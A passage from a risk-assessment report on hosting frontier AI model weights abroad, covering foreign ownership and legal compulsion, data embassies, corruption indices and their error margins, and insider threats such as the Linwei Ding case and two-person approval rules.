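A data center in a safe country may still be exposed to another state's law through its owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applied this idea to customers. Anthropic had already barred use of its services in certain places, including China, but companies from those places were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore barred organizations subject to control from those places, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

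Anthropic reasoned that authoritarian countries can compel these companies by law to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies would struggle to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build tools for hostile militaries or to train rival models by distillation.

Chinese law requires any organization or citizen to assist the country's intelligence agencies, which may work abroad as well as at home. It is less clear whether this duty binds a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, but it does bind a parent company in Shanghai, which can replace the subsidiary's managers.

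Anthropic wrote its rule for customers, who never hold the weights. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the data center's operator, the building's owner and the firms that maintain the machines.

The 50 percent line can be both too lenient and too strict. A state fund with 40 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the chief executive has more power over a company than a passive investor with 60 percent. Anthropic's broader wording about control could cover the fund, but only if someone finds out about the arrangement. Chains of ownership also complicate the threshold. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of an operator, it controls the operator with an economic share of only 36 percent.

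The rule also applies regardless of a firm's conduct. A firm with a spotless record loses access when a Chinese company buys it, while an independent firm that earns most of its income in China keeps access, even though Beijing may have more influence over it. Majority Chinese ownership is a good reason to reject an operator, but its absence shouldn't count for much in the operator's favor until an assessor has also looked at its loans and major customers.

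The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. An American developer that stores a copy of its weights in Tokyo is still subject to American demands for that copy, and the copy also falls under Japan's legal powers.

### Data embassies

One proposed remedy is a data embassy, which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines as a data center that is physically in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another.

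Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, under a June 2017 agreement. Cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how much the country depended on its digital systems, and it wanted copies of its essential records abroad. ComplexDiscovery reports that a data center in Betzdorf holds Estonia's land, population and business registers and its state gazette. Luxembourg treats the site as inviolable, in the spirit of the treaty that protects embassies. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

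Estonia stores its own state records in Luxembourg, which has little reason to want them. But frontier weights belong to a private company and would be valuable to almost any host. A developer would also need its home government to take part in a similar arrangement, because a company can't sign a treaty.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something closer to what a developer would need. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, opened for public comment in April 2025, has three kinds of hub. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), a foreign government, the "guest country", would run a private hub by itself. In an extended hub, an authorized operator would serve itself or others under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a local provider would run the machines, but a foreign state would have jurisdiction over the customer's data.

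An American developer would probably fit best in an extended hub, where it or an American cloud company could control the machines. A virtual hub would be a bad choice for weights, since a Saudi provider's staff would have physical access to them. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub can be a whole data center or a physically isolated section of one. A section may share its power, cooling and corridors with parts of the building where Saudi law still applies.

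Developers cannot yet rely on anything in the draft. Saudi Arabia had not enacted it a year after the consultation, when CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described it.

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a white paper with a framework for negotiating such agreements. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The most useful proposal for weights is that both sides log every request for access or disclosure and let an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the log. A secret British-style notice would breach that rule. The framework also calls for a documented exit plan, which would help if the host tried to keep data in place.

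Immunity works against officials who obey the law. A prosecutor or regulator would have no authority over the site, and an operator that received a demand would have legal grounds to refuse it and a foreign government's support. To block orders for technical help, the agreement has to protect the operator and its staff as well as the building, because otherwise the host can serve its order on a technician at home.

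Immunity doesn't stop an intelligence service that is willing to act in secret. A host state may also violate immunity openly, as Ecuador did in April 2024 when its police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president. Mexico broke off relations. The threat of losing relations may deter a host that values them, but breaking them off would not recover copied weights. A legal exemption also doesn't stop an attack by a third country. Iranian state media claimed that one of the Amazon sites hit in March 2026 was in Bahrain, which had issued its decree eight years earlier.

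A host government can also stop supporting the agreement, or lose power to one that opposes it. The white paper warns that these arrangements fail when governments don't stay committed across political cycles. A developer should therefore negotiate a notice period and an explicit right to erase its weights before the immunity ends.

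## Corruption and the quality of institutions

A thief who has no legal power over a data center may be able to bribe someone with access. Corruption, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, makes such theft cheaper to attempt and more likely to succeed, and makes the thief less likely to go to prison. Foreign intelligence services and criminals gain the most from corruption, because the host state has other ways to get access.

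### How corruption leads to theft

An attacker could bribe a guard to let in a visitor without recording the visit, or bribe a technician who works alone on machines that hold the weights. Local pay affects how tempting the bribe is. Attackers in RAND's OC4 category can spend up to $10 million on one operation. A $100,000 bribe would use 1 percent of that budget, and it would equal almost 17 years' pay for a guard who earns $6,000 a year or eight months' pay for a technician who earns $150,000.

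Bribery also works in countries with fairly good reputations for controlling corruption. Between 2012 and 2017, Muhammad Fahd paid employees at an AT&T call center near Seattle to unlock customers' phones and later to install malicious software on the company's network. AT&T lost about $200 million before investigators stopped him.

Corrupt officials can sell access to the hardware. A bribed fire inspector can bring a thief along as an assistant, and a bribed customs officer can leave a thief alone with a shipment of servers. If customs officers often hold shipments for weeks until someone pays a bribe, a delay that gave an intruder time with the equipment would look normal to the operator.

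Corrupt purchasing gives untrustworthy firms access to the facility. A manager who takes a kickback from a maintenance company has a reason to hide its failings. Corrupt contractors can also obtain secrets they didn't set out to get. Leonard Francis, who supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports, bribed officers to let him overcharge the Navy, and some of them gave him classified ship schedules. A foreign intelligence service could have bought them through him.

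If the police take bribes, they may never investigate a break-in, or the suspects may hear about the investigation in time to flee. The developer may then never learn whether the intruder came for copper cable or the model weights. Operators also rely on police records to vet staff, and this check is worthless if anyone can buy a clearance certificate.

Differences in corruption between countries matter more when a theft needs several accomplices. Suppose a thief must bribe both a guard and a technician. If each has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that both accept is 1 percent. At 30 percent each, it is 9 percent, so tripling each person's chance of accepting makes the thief nine times as likely to get both. This assumes that the two decide independently. If a corrupt supervisor can make both cooperate, the thief has to persuade only one person, and requiring two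 people for a sensitive task adds little protection.

### The Corruption Perceptions Index

Assessors tend to start with country indices because nobody publishes figures on how many data center guards take bribes. The best known index is the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization. Scores run from 0 (most corrupt) to 100 (cleanest), and the latest edition, from February 2026, covers 182 countries and territories.

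Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* combines ratings from 13 sources, produced by 12 other institutions. The ratings reflect what country experts and business people thought about public-sector corruption in the past two years. To put a rating on the common scale, Transparency International subtracts that source's average in a baseline year, divides by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread), multiplies by 20 and adds 45. A rating one standard deviation above the baseline average therefore becomes 65. A country's score is the plain average of its converted ratings, and only countries with at least three ratings get a score.

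The individual ratings are coarser than the final CPI score. The Economist Intelligence Unit, for instance, rates corruption in whole numbers from 0 to 4, so its converted ratings can take only five values, about 16 points apart. If its analysts move a country with eight sources by one step, that country's CPI score changes by two points.

Each score has a standard error, which is larger when the sources disagree. Our World in Data, a statistics site that republishes the index, describes the margin of error as a 90 percent confidence interval, which is about 1.64 standard errors on either side of the score.

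Transparency International's *Technical Note on the Methodology* (2025) describes a small change of method in the latest edition. The organisation used to calculate countries' results from each executive's answers to the World Economic Forum's survey, but now uses the Forum's own country totals. Converted ratings from individual sources can therefore no longer be compared with those of earlier years, though Transparency International still treats overall scores as comparable back to 2012.

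### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) cover more than 200 economies and score six aspects of government separately. Two of these, control of corruption and rule of law, matter most for theft. Rule of law is more relevant to the risk that police won't investigate, because it covers the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime.

Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe how the World Bank combines 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms as well as expert ratings. The statistical model treats every source as an imperfect signal of something nobody can observe directly:

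y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the source's rating of a country, g is the country's true level of governance and ε is the source's error. The constants α and β convert the source's scale to a common one. The World Bank estimates the typical size of each source's error, σ, and gives source k the weight

w(k) = (1/σ(k)²) / (1 + Σ 1/σ(j)²)

where the sum runs over all the sources that cover the country. Sources with smaller errors count for more. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the weights add up to less than one, which pulls every estimate toward the world average. The pull is strongest for countries with few sources. If a country had a single source whose error varied as much as governance varies between countries, its estimate would fall halfway between that source's rating and the average. An assessor should therefore be wary of a middling score for a small state that few organizations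 rate.

The World Bank revised the method in December 2025. It dropped three sources, added three surveys and allowed the world average to change over time. It also introduced a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for an imaginary country with the best possible rating from every globally representative source. Because the World Bank recalculated all scores back to 1996, new scores aren't comparable with those from older editions.

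Governance scores have margins of error wide enough to affect comparisons between countries. One country in the World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (WGI) database scored 21.4 for control of corruption in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 15.5 to 27.2. Singapore's anti-corruption agency, CPIB, lists Singapore's last three scores without margins in its *Worldwide Governance Indicators*. They were 89.01, 86.80 and 87.69, which ranked Singapore sixth, eighth and then fifth in the world. If Singapore's margin is also about six points, those changes in rank are not meaningful. Across all six indicators, Jiang and colleagues found that a little over 60 percent of country pairs differed statistically in 2024, so more than a third of pairs can't be ranked using the WGI.

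The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) and the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) aren't independent evidence, because 11 of the 12 institutions behind the CPI also supply data for the WGI. If a country does well on both, the two results mostly reflect the same organizations' opinions.

### The Global Cybersecurity Index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes a Global Cybersecurity Index that covers countries' legal, technical and organizational measures, their training and other capacity building, and their cooperation with others. In the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, ITU thanks the national contacts who collected data on their own countries' commitments.

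Governments choose those contacts, who fill in a questionnaire and can comment on the final assessment. If a country didn't respond, ITU staff researched the answers themselves and sent them to the government for comment. ITU staff also reviewed the evidence, which by ITU's count came to more than 30,000 web addresses and 1,000 documents for the 2024 edition. Their review can confirm that a country has a cybersecurity law or an emergency response team, but not how well either one works.

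ITU replaced its ranking of countries with five tiers in 2024. The top tier holds 46 of 194 countries and, according to the exam-preparation site Drishti IAS, covers scores of 95 to 100. Ranks for the 2024 edition still circulate. According to eGA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, eGA, an Estonian organization that runs a rival index, calculated its version of the ranks from the scores, and ITU doesn't endorse it. ITU publishes no margin of error, and it is preparing a sixth edition with a new questionnaire.

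### Three countries compared

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have agreements with the United States for frontier data centers, and Malaysia already hosts a large cluster of data centers in Johor, next to Singapore. All three are in the top tier of ITU's cybersecurity index, so the index can't distinguish between them. Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table* gives the following scores.

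| Country | CPI score | Standard error | 90 percent range | Lowest and highest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 69 | 2.25 | 65.3 to 72.7 | 59 and 87 |
| Saudi Arabia | 57 | 3.84 | 50.7 to 63.3 | 39 and 77 |
| Malaysia | 52 | 1.29 | 49.9 to 54.1 | 40 and 64 |

To test whether a difference between two countries' scores is real, an assessor squares the two standard errors, adds them, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.64. The difference has to be larger than this margin. The Emirates lead Saudi Arabia by 12 points against a margin of 7.3, and Malaysia by 17 points against a margin of 4.3, so both differences are real. Saudi Arabia's lead of five points over Malaysia is within the margin of 6.6, so the index gives no good reason to prefer either.

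The published standard errors are probably too small for this purpose. The usual formula, the standard deviation of a country's source scores divided by the square root of the number of sources, gives about 3.5 for the Emirates, 5.3 for Saudi Arabia and 2.3 for Malaysia. The published figures are close to the results of also applying a finite population correction, as if the 13 sources were all the opinions that could exist. Without that correction, the margin of error for the difference between the Emirates and Saudi Arabia rises to 10.4 points, and the 12-point difference only just exceeds it.

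The separate ratings are more informative than their average. Six of the seven sources that cover both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates rate the Emirates higher. Three sources rate Saudi Arabia above Malaysia, two rate Malaysia higher, and two rate them equally. Saudi Arabia scores 77 in the business school IMD's survey of executives but 39 from the Bertelsmann Foundation's experts, who judge whether officials who abuse their positions face punishment. Jiang and colleagues note that survey respondents can be reluctant to answer sensitive questions, and executives who do business in an authoritarian state have good reason to be. The Bertelsmann rating is probably more useful for assessing the risk that bribed officials go unpunished.

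Malaysia's lowest rating, 40, comes from the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy. The World Bank removed that source from the WGI in 2025 because its designers meant it for studying individual countries in depth, not for comparing them. Without that rating, Malaysia's average would be 53.5.

### What the indices miss

The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) covers only public-sector corruption, as the law firm Steptoe points out. It is therefore relevant to inspectors, customs officers and police, but only indirectly to the guards and technicians at a commercial data center, who work closest to the machines and are private employees.

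A country score also doesn't measure conditions at a particular data center. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and a data center there may employ guards from Nepal and engineers from India. Expert opinion about Emirati officials is a poor guide to whether those guards would take a bribe. The site's wages and supervision probably matter more than the national score.

A government can control bribery well and still be dangerous to a developer. The United Arab Emirates scores 69 and the United States 64, a difference within the margin of error. But Reuters revealed in 2019 that the Emirates had hired former American intelligence staff to hack the phones of activists, foreign officials and some Americans. Low corruption may even make a hostile host state more capable, because a disciplined security service can carry out such orders better than a corrupt one.

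Comparing countries by CPI score alone sometimes leads to plainly bad advice. China scores 43 and India 39, a statistically significant difference by the published standard errors. An American developer following these scores would store its weights in China rather than India, even though China's intelligence law lets officers demand them.

The cybersecurity index is also a misleading guide to corruption. *India Secures Tier-1 Rank in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (Mishra, 2024) gives India's score as 98.49 out of 100. India's laws, strategies and response teams may deserve that score, but they have little to do with whether a customs officer in Chennai takes bribes. Averaging it with India's CPI score would give about 69, the same as the Emirates' CPI score, but the result would not be a meaningful measure of either cybersecurity or corruption.

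### Whether the scores predict wrongdoing

Corruption scores contain some information about how people behave. In the best-known test, the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel compared an early version of the World Bank's corruption indicator with unpaid parking fines among United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore the fines. The diplomats left more than 150,000 fines unpaid between late 1997 and the end of 2002, and those from countries with worse scores broke the rules more often. But violations fell by about 98 percent after the city gained the power to remove diplomatic license plates in 2002. Enforcement affected behavior far more than differences between countries did, which is encouraging for an operator that supervises its staff closely.

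Benjamin Olken compared villagers' beliefs about corruption in road projects with physical evidence from several hundred Indonesian villages. Engineers dug samples from the new roads to estimate what they should have cost, which showed how much money was missing. When missing spending was 10 percent higher, villagers were only 0.8 percent more likely to report corruption. The villagers lived beside the roads, so foreign experts who rate a whole country probably judge any one project no better.

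Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. Mireille Razafindrakoto and François Roubaud asked specialists in eight African countries to predict what people would answer in household surveys about bribery. The specialists greatly overestimated how many people had paid a bribe in the past year. If several indices rely on specialists who share the same view of a country, the indices' agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

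The World Bank has answered some of its critics with its own tests. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the WGI 35 times, leaving out a different source each time, and the results correlated with the full version at 0.96 or higher. When they weighted all sources equally, the correlations were at least 0.97. They also argue that perceptions are sometimes the only evidence of corruption, because it leaves few records, and that perceptions are harder for governments to manipulate than indicators that count laws. They accept that ideology and recent events can influence opinions, and recommend using the scores with audits and other objective evidence.

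These tests show that the scores don't depend much on any one source or on the weights. They can't show that the scores are right, because none of them would detect an error that most sources share. Shared errors also make the published margins of error too narrow. Suppose nine sources each have a typical error of 0.6 on the World Bank's original scale, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.2, but if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.4. The World Bank tries to limit the problem by excluding expert ratings that openly draw on other sources. Kaufmann and Kraay, who created the indicators, also analyzed the effect of correlated errors in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), their last paper before the revision.

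No public study seems to link any of these indices to the theft of model weights. Researchers can't test for such a link yet because they would need a set of known thefts, and no case has been publicly confirmed. Applying findings about parking tickets and village roads to a guarded data center is a matter of judgment.

The scores are still useful for deciding where to investigate further. A difference of 30 points on the CPI very likely reflects a real difference in how officials behave, while a difference of five is usually too small to matter. The World Bank says the WGI are often too coarse to guide specific reforms and encourages users to look at the individual ratings behind them. For a data center, an assessor would also want local evidence on each route to the weights: how long server shipments wait at customs, who owns the maintenance firm, and whether a local court has recently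 convicted anyone of bribing a guard or an inspector.

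## Insiders: employees, contractors and people under pressure

An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, helps a thief or is careless. Examples include guards and technicians who take bribes, engineers who copy files for their own use, and employees who give in to threats. Insiders can also be contractors, who often repair the cooling or replace failed disks.

### Four kinds of insider

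An insider who steals for gain plans to sell the material or use it in a new job or company. The country affects how likely the thief is to go to prison and how much the money buys locally. But the thief can look for a buyer anywhere, so the risk from this kind of insider depends only moderately on the country.

A placed agent applies for the job on behalf of a state. Any capable intelligence service can try this in an open labor market, and remote work has made it easier. In July 2025 an American judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pass as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. The host state can place an agent much more easily because it can provide genuine papers and a clean police record.

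A coerced insider acts because someone threatens their family, their freedom or their right to stay in the country. The choice of host country affects this kind of insider risk the most. A technician whose parents live in the host country has good reason to fear its security service, and a migrant worker can lose both job and home if the state cancels their residence permit. The threat can also come from another state. A technician in Dublin with close family in Russia may be exposed to pressure from the Russian government, and moving the data center to another safe country would not help.

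Careless insiders mean no harm, but they may hold a door open for a stranger or approve a request without reading it. They work in every country, and their number probably depends more on the operator's training and staff turnover than on where the building is.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI case shows how hard it can be to tell someone stealing for personal gain from someone working for a state. Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and at trial they put the total at more than 2,000 pages (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of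 Economic Espionage*). The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

A few weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October 2022, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He didn't tell Google about the job offer or the company. Prosecutors claim, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his badge at the Google office several times so that he would seem to be at work. The intern may have thought of it as a favor, in which case one insider took advantage of another's carelessness.

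Google had more safeguards than most data centers. It logged file transfers, compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and limited network access from China. But Ding had copied the material into another format before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a later batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

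Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google searched his network history only after learning, around 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors there as Zhisuan's chief executive. It found the earlier uploads more than 19 months after the first one. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government,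 and the evidence suggested only that Ding later hoped to make money from the government, according to the judge's order as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

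Whether the buyer of stolen secrets is a company or a government matters a great deal in court. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarizes the ruling as finding proof of theft but not of a state's involvement. The distinction matters less when assessing a country's security risk, because Chinese intelligence officers can demand whatever a company in Shanghai holds. A thief who wants only money can therefore still deliver a developer's secrets to a state.

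The sentence of less than a year was also short for a theft that went on for almost a year. Each count carried a maximum of ten years. In a separate case about military technology, the US Department of Justice reported a sentence of nearly four years for an engineer who had sought funding from Chinese talent programs. If a thief can receive less than a year in a country with independent courts and a motivated FBI, an assessor shouldn't assume that fear of prison will deter staff from stealing elsewhere.

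### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

None of the other recent cases has produced a conviction so far as is publicly known, so what follows are allegations.

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers from Iran, two sisters and the husband of one of them, who had worked at Google and two other technology companies. San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* reports that they allegedly took secrets about processor security and cryptography, shared them across one another's work devices and sent some to Iran. Google's systems detected one sister's transfers in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside the company. Prosecutors claim that the couple then spent months photographing computer screens, which monitoring file transfers would not catch. The case involves chips for mobile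 devices, so it relates to AI only indirectly.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, nine days later, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had evidence of plans to place more devices, and that the room had no security camera. The criminal complaint doesn't give a motive. A judge ordered him held after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* (Law360, 2026), but those ties are not evidence that the Saudi government sent him.

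Elon Musk's company xAI is suing a former engineer whom it accuses of taking secrets about its chatbot Grok, selling millions of dollars of stock and joining a competitor. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* also cites a count of about 1,500 US federal trade-secret cases in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. Most of these cases do not involve AI.

All of these cases concern documents, designs or conversations rather than weights, and OpenAI said it had no indication that its engineer had taken any weights. This affects how much an assessor can learn from the cases. Nobody can photograph a terabyte of weights off a screen, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a few hundred PDFs. But technicians at a serving site move full copies of the weights as part of their work, so a large transfer there may look routine.

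All of the cases also come from the United States, mostly from developers' own offices. American companies report thefts to American prosecutors, who publish what they find, so the lack of similar cases from Johor or Abu Dhabi doesn't show that insider security is good there.

### What vetting can check

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. An applicant for an American clearance lists up to ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results against 13 guidelines, including foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct. The aim is to find people who have a reason to steal or who would be easy to pressure.

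A developer can't order security clearances for the staff of a commercial data center. In the United States, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant for work on classified information. Normally only citizens qualify, so most technicians at a site in Warsaw or Mumbai couldn't get an American clearance.

The developer can run its own background checks, but governments hold the most useful records and rarely open them to a foreign company. European Union law also limits who may process criminal records. If a candidate has lived in three countries, the developer has to make inquiries in all three, and in a few countries even making inquiries is dangerous. In March 2023, Chinese authorities detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm.

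That leaves the host state's own vetting, which mainly shows that the host trusts the person. It helps against criminals and other countries' spies, so an operator in Britain would be sensible to prefer staff with a British clearance. But it offers no protection against the host itself. If the host's security service vets the staff, it learns who works near the weights and which of them have debts or secrets. It can also reject candidates it can't influence and approve its own agents.

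Foreign intelligence services could also use stolen vetting files to find out who has access and who needs money. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the 2015 breach that exposed the clearance files of more than 20 million people in the United States.

Even a perfect background check covers only what happened before the person was hired. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and he received the job offer from China after that upload, so a thorough investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing.

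### Judging people by nationality

Some governments and companies would rather exclude whole groups. Senators Grassley and Banks asked AI companies how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, treating citizenship as a measure of risk. They had a reason to, because China's intelligence law binds every Chinese citizen, and a state can most easily threaten people whose families live under its control.

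The objection to excluding people by nationality is that it punishes them for what their government might do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nationals of one country had a 0.5 percent chance of stealing weights each year, against 0.1 percent for everyone else. Excluding them would lower the risk, but in any year 995 of every 1,000 people excluded would not have stolen anything. Assuming a fivefold difference also favors the rule. Nobody has measured the real difference, and prosecution records could overstate it because prosecutors find more cases in the groups they investigate most.

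Under the China Initiative, which began in Donald Trump's first term, the US Justice Department prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended the program in 2022. A judge acquitted one of the academics, Anming Hu, because there was no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA about his research grants, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Cases like his give honest employees a reason to hide innocent foreign contacts, which security teams need them to report.

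The better response to the security concern is to base access on role and behavior. Only people whose work requires access to the weights should have it, whatever their nationality, and the operator should monitor all of them in the same way. The warning signs in Ding's case were the uploads, the undeclared company and the badge scans on days when he was abroad, and an investigator could have acted on them without knowing his personal history.

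This doesn't remove the problem of coercion, because a person under threat may behave normally until the day of the theft. But nationality is a crude guide to that danger as well. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. An operator can ask all staff with sensitive access about close family abroad, and give them a confidential way to report a threat without losing their jobs. A nationality rule would also be unworkable at a foreign site, where most of the staff may be citizens of the host country.

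### Requiring two people

The usual way to limit what any one person can do is to require a second person to approve the action. Suppose that 200 people have enough access to take the weights, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of trying and succeeding. These numbers and the others in this calculation are invented. If the people act independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

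1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If the 200 people are split into 20 teams of ten and nobody can export weights without a teammate's approval, a theft requires two dishonest people on the same team. Each team contains 45 pairs, so there are 900 pairs across the 20 teams. The chance that both members of a given pair are dishonest is 0.1 percent squared, or one in a million. The yearly chance of theft therefore falls to about 0.09 percent.

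Part of the protection comes from keeping the teams small. If any two of the 200 people could approve each other's requests, there would be 19,900 pairs, and the chance would be about 1.7 percent instead of 0.09 percent. Even 0.09 percent may be too high for thieves acting on their own, because each would have to find the other, and a thief who sounds out the wrong colleague risks being reported to the security team.

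Careless colleagues weaken two-person approval far more than conspirators do. If one person in ten approves requests without reading them, a thief with nine teammates has a 61 percent chance of having at least one such colleague, and the yearly chance of theft rises back to about 11.5 percent. The intern who scanned Ding's badge gave this kind of help. An operator that relies on two-person approval should occasionally test it with requests that staff ought to refuse.

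The calculation also fails for a state, because a state chooses whom to recruit. Its first recruit can tell it which colleagues are in debt or have relatives it could threaten, which makes the second easier to find. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the host state decides to take the weights through insiders, and a 40 percent chance that it then manages to recruit two members of one team. That adds a 2 percent risk of theft each year, more than 20 times the 0.09 percent from independent thieves. Requiring three people would cut the independent figure to about 0.0002 percent, but if the state could still recruit three teammates 30 percent of the time, the risk from the state would fall only to 1.5 percent.

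States have recruited more than one person at the same company before. American prosecutors accused Saudi Arabia of using two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up information about critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, and the other left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him. Family ties are another reason not to assume that insiders act independently. The three Iranian engineers would be an example if the charges against them are true.

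The host state may not need to recruit anyone if it can serve a secret order on the operator, whose manager can then instruct both technicians to cooperate. The second approver should therefore work for the developer and live in another country, where the host has no police and usually no legal power. This is one of the few staffing rules that still helps when the host state is the attacker, but it is somewhat inconvenient, since a repair in Singapore might have to wait until morning in California.

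### How far developers claim to guard against insiders

Google told Mint that it restricts badge access and makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers aren't allowed. Such measures don't show which insiders a company expects to stop.

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it did not claim to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling more capable models, contained a security standard called ASL-3. In the 14 May 2025 version, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The standard excluded state programs that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an insider.

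The May version also excluded insiders who work for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered basic insiders, who have neither. It therefore did not cover placed agents or people under pressure from a state, the insider risks that depend most on the country. It also did not cover people who steal for money if they have, or can request, access to those systems.

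In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their data centers, so an executive at one of them could order a team to open the machines and take the weights. The policy's security standard covered corporate espionage teams, and the critic doubted that Anthropic could stop one with unlimited physical access. He thought such a theft was unlikely, and guessed there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he argued that the policy promised protection regardless of how likely the attack was.

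Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because people with authorized access at a partner company count as insiders. He added that the standard was mainly meant to address the danger from individual terrorists and small groups, and that stopping most opportunistic attackers would be enough for that. Others pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data.

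The two sides never agreed on who counts as an insider. The phrase "access to systems that process model weights", read literally, might cover thousands of people at the cloud companies. The Anthropic employee said he had understood it to mean authorized access to the weights themselves, which far fewer people have. He said he didn't know why the policy used the broader wording and that he would press for a clearer text.

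Anthropic's reasoning about terrorists was defensible for the models of 2025, but it doesn't help much with choosing a country, because hostile states are the main concern in that choice. The ambiguity about who counts as an insider is also worst for sites abroad. The text did not settle whether a local technician who works for the operator and can open the machines is an insider whom the standard excluded or an outsider whom Anthropic had promised to stop.

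Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so an assessor shouldn't treat the 2025 exclusions as its current position. For each foreign site, the assessor should ask any developer how many people can touch a machine that holds usable weights, who employs them, and whether the developer claims its security would hold if one of them worked for the host state.

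## How far a secure facility makes up for a risky country

Two data centers in the same city can pose very different risks to model weights. One may belong to the cloud provider that serves the model, while the other may rent the room next to the weights to a rival's engineers. Brookings expects the risk of hosting abroad, and how far it can be reduced, to depend on who operates the facility and what work is done there, as well as on the host country. An assessor should therefore judge the site separately from the country, then ask how much of the country's risk the site can remove.

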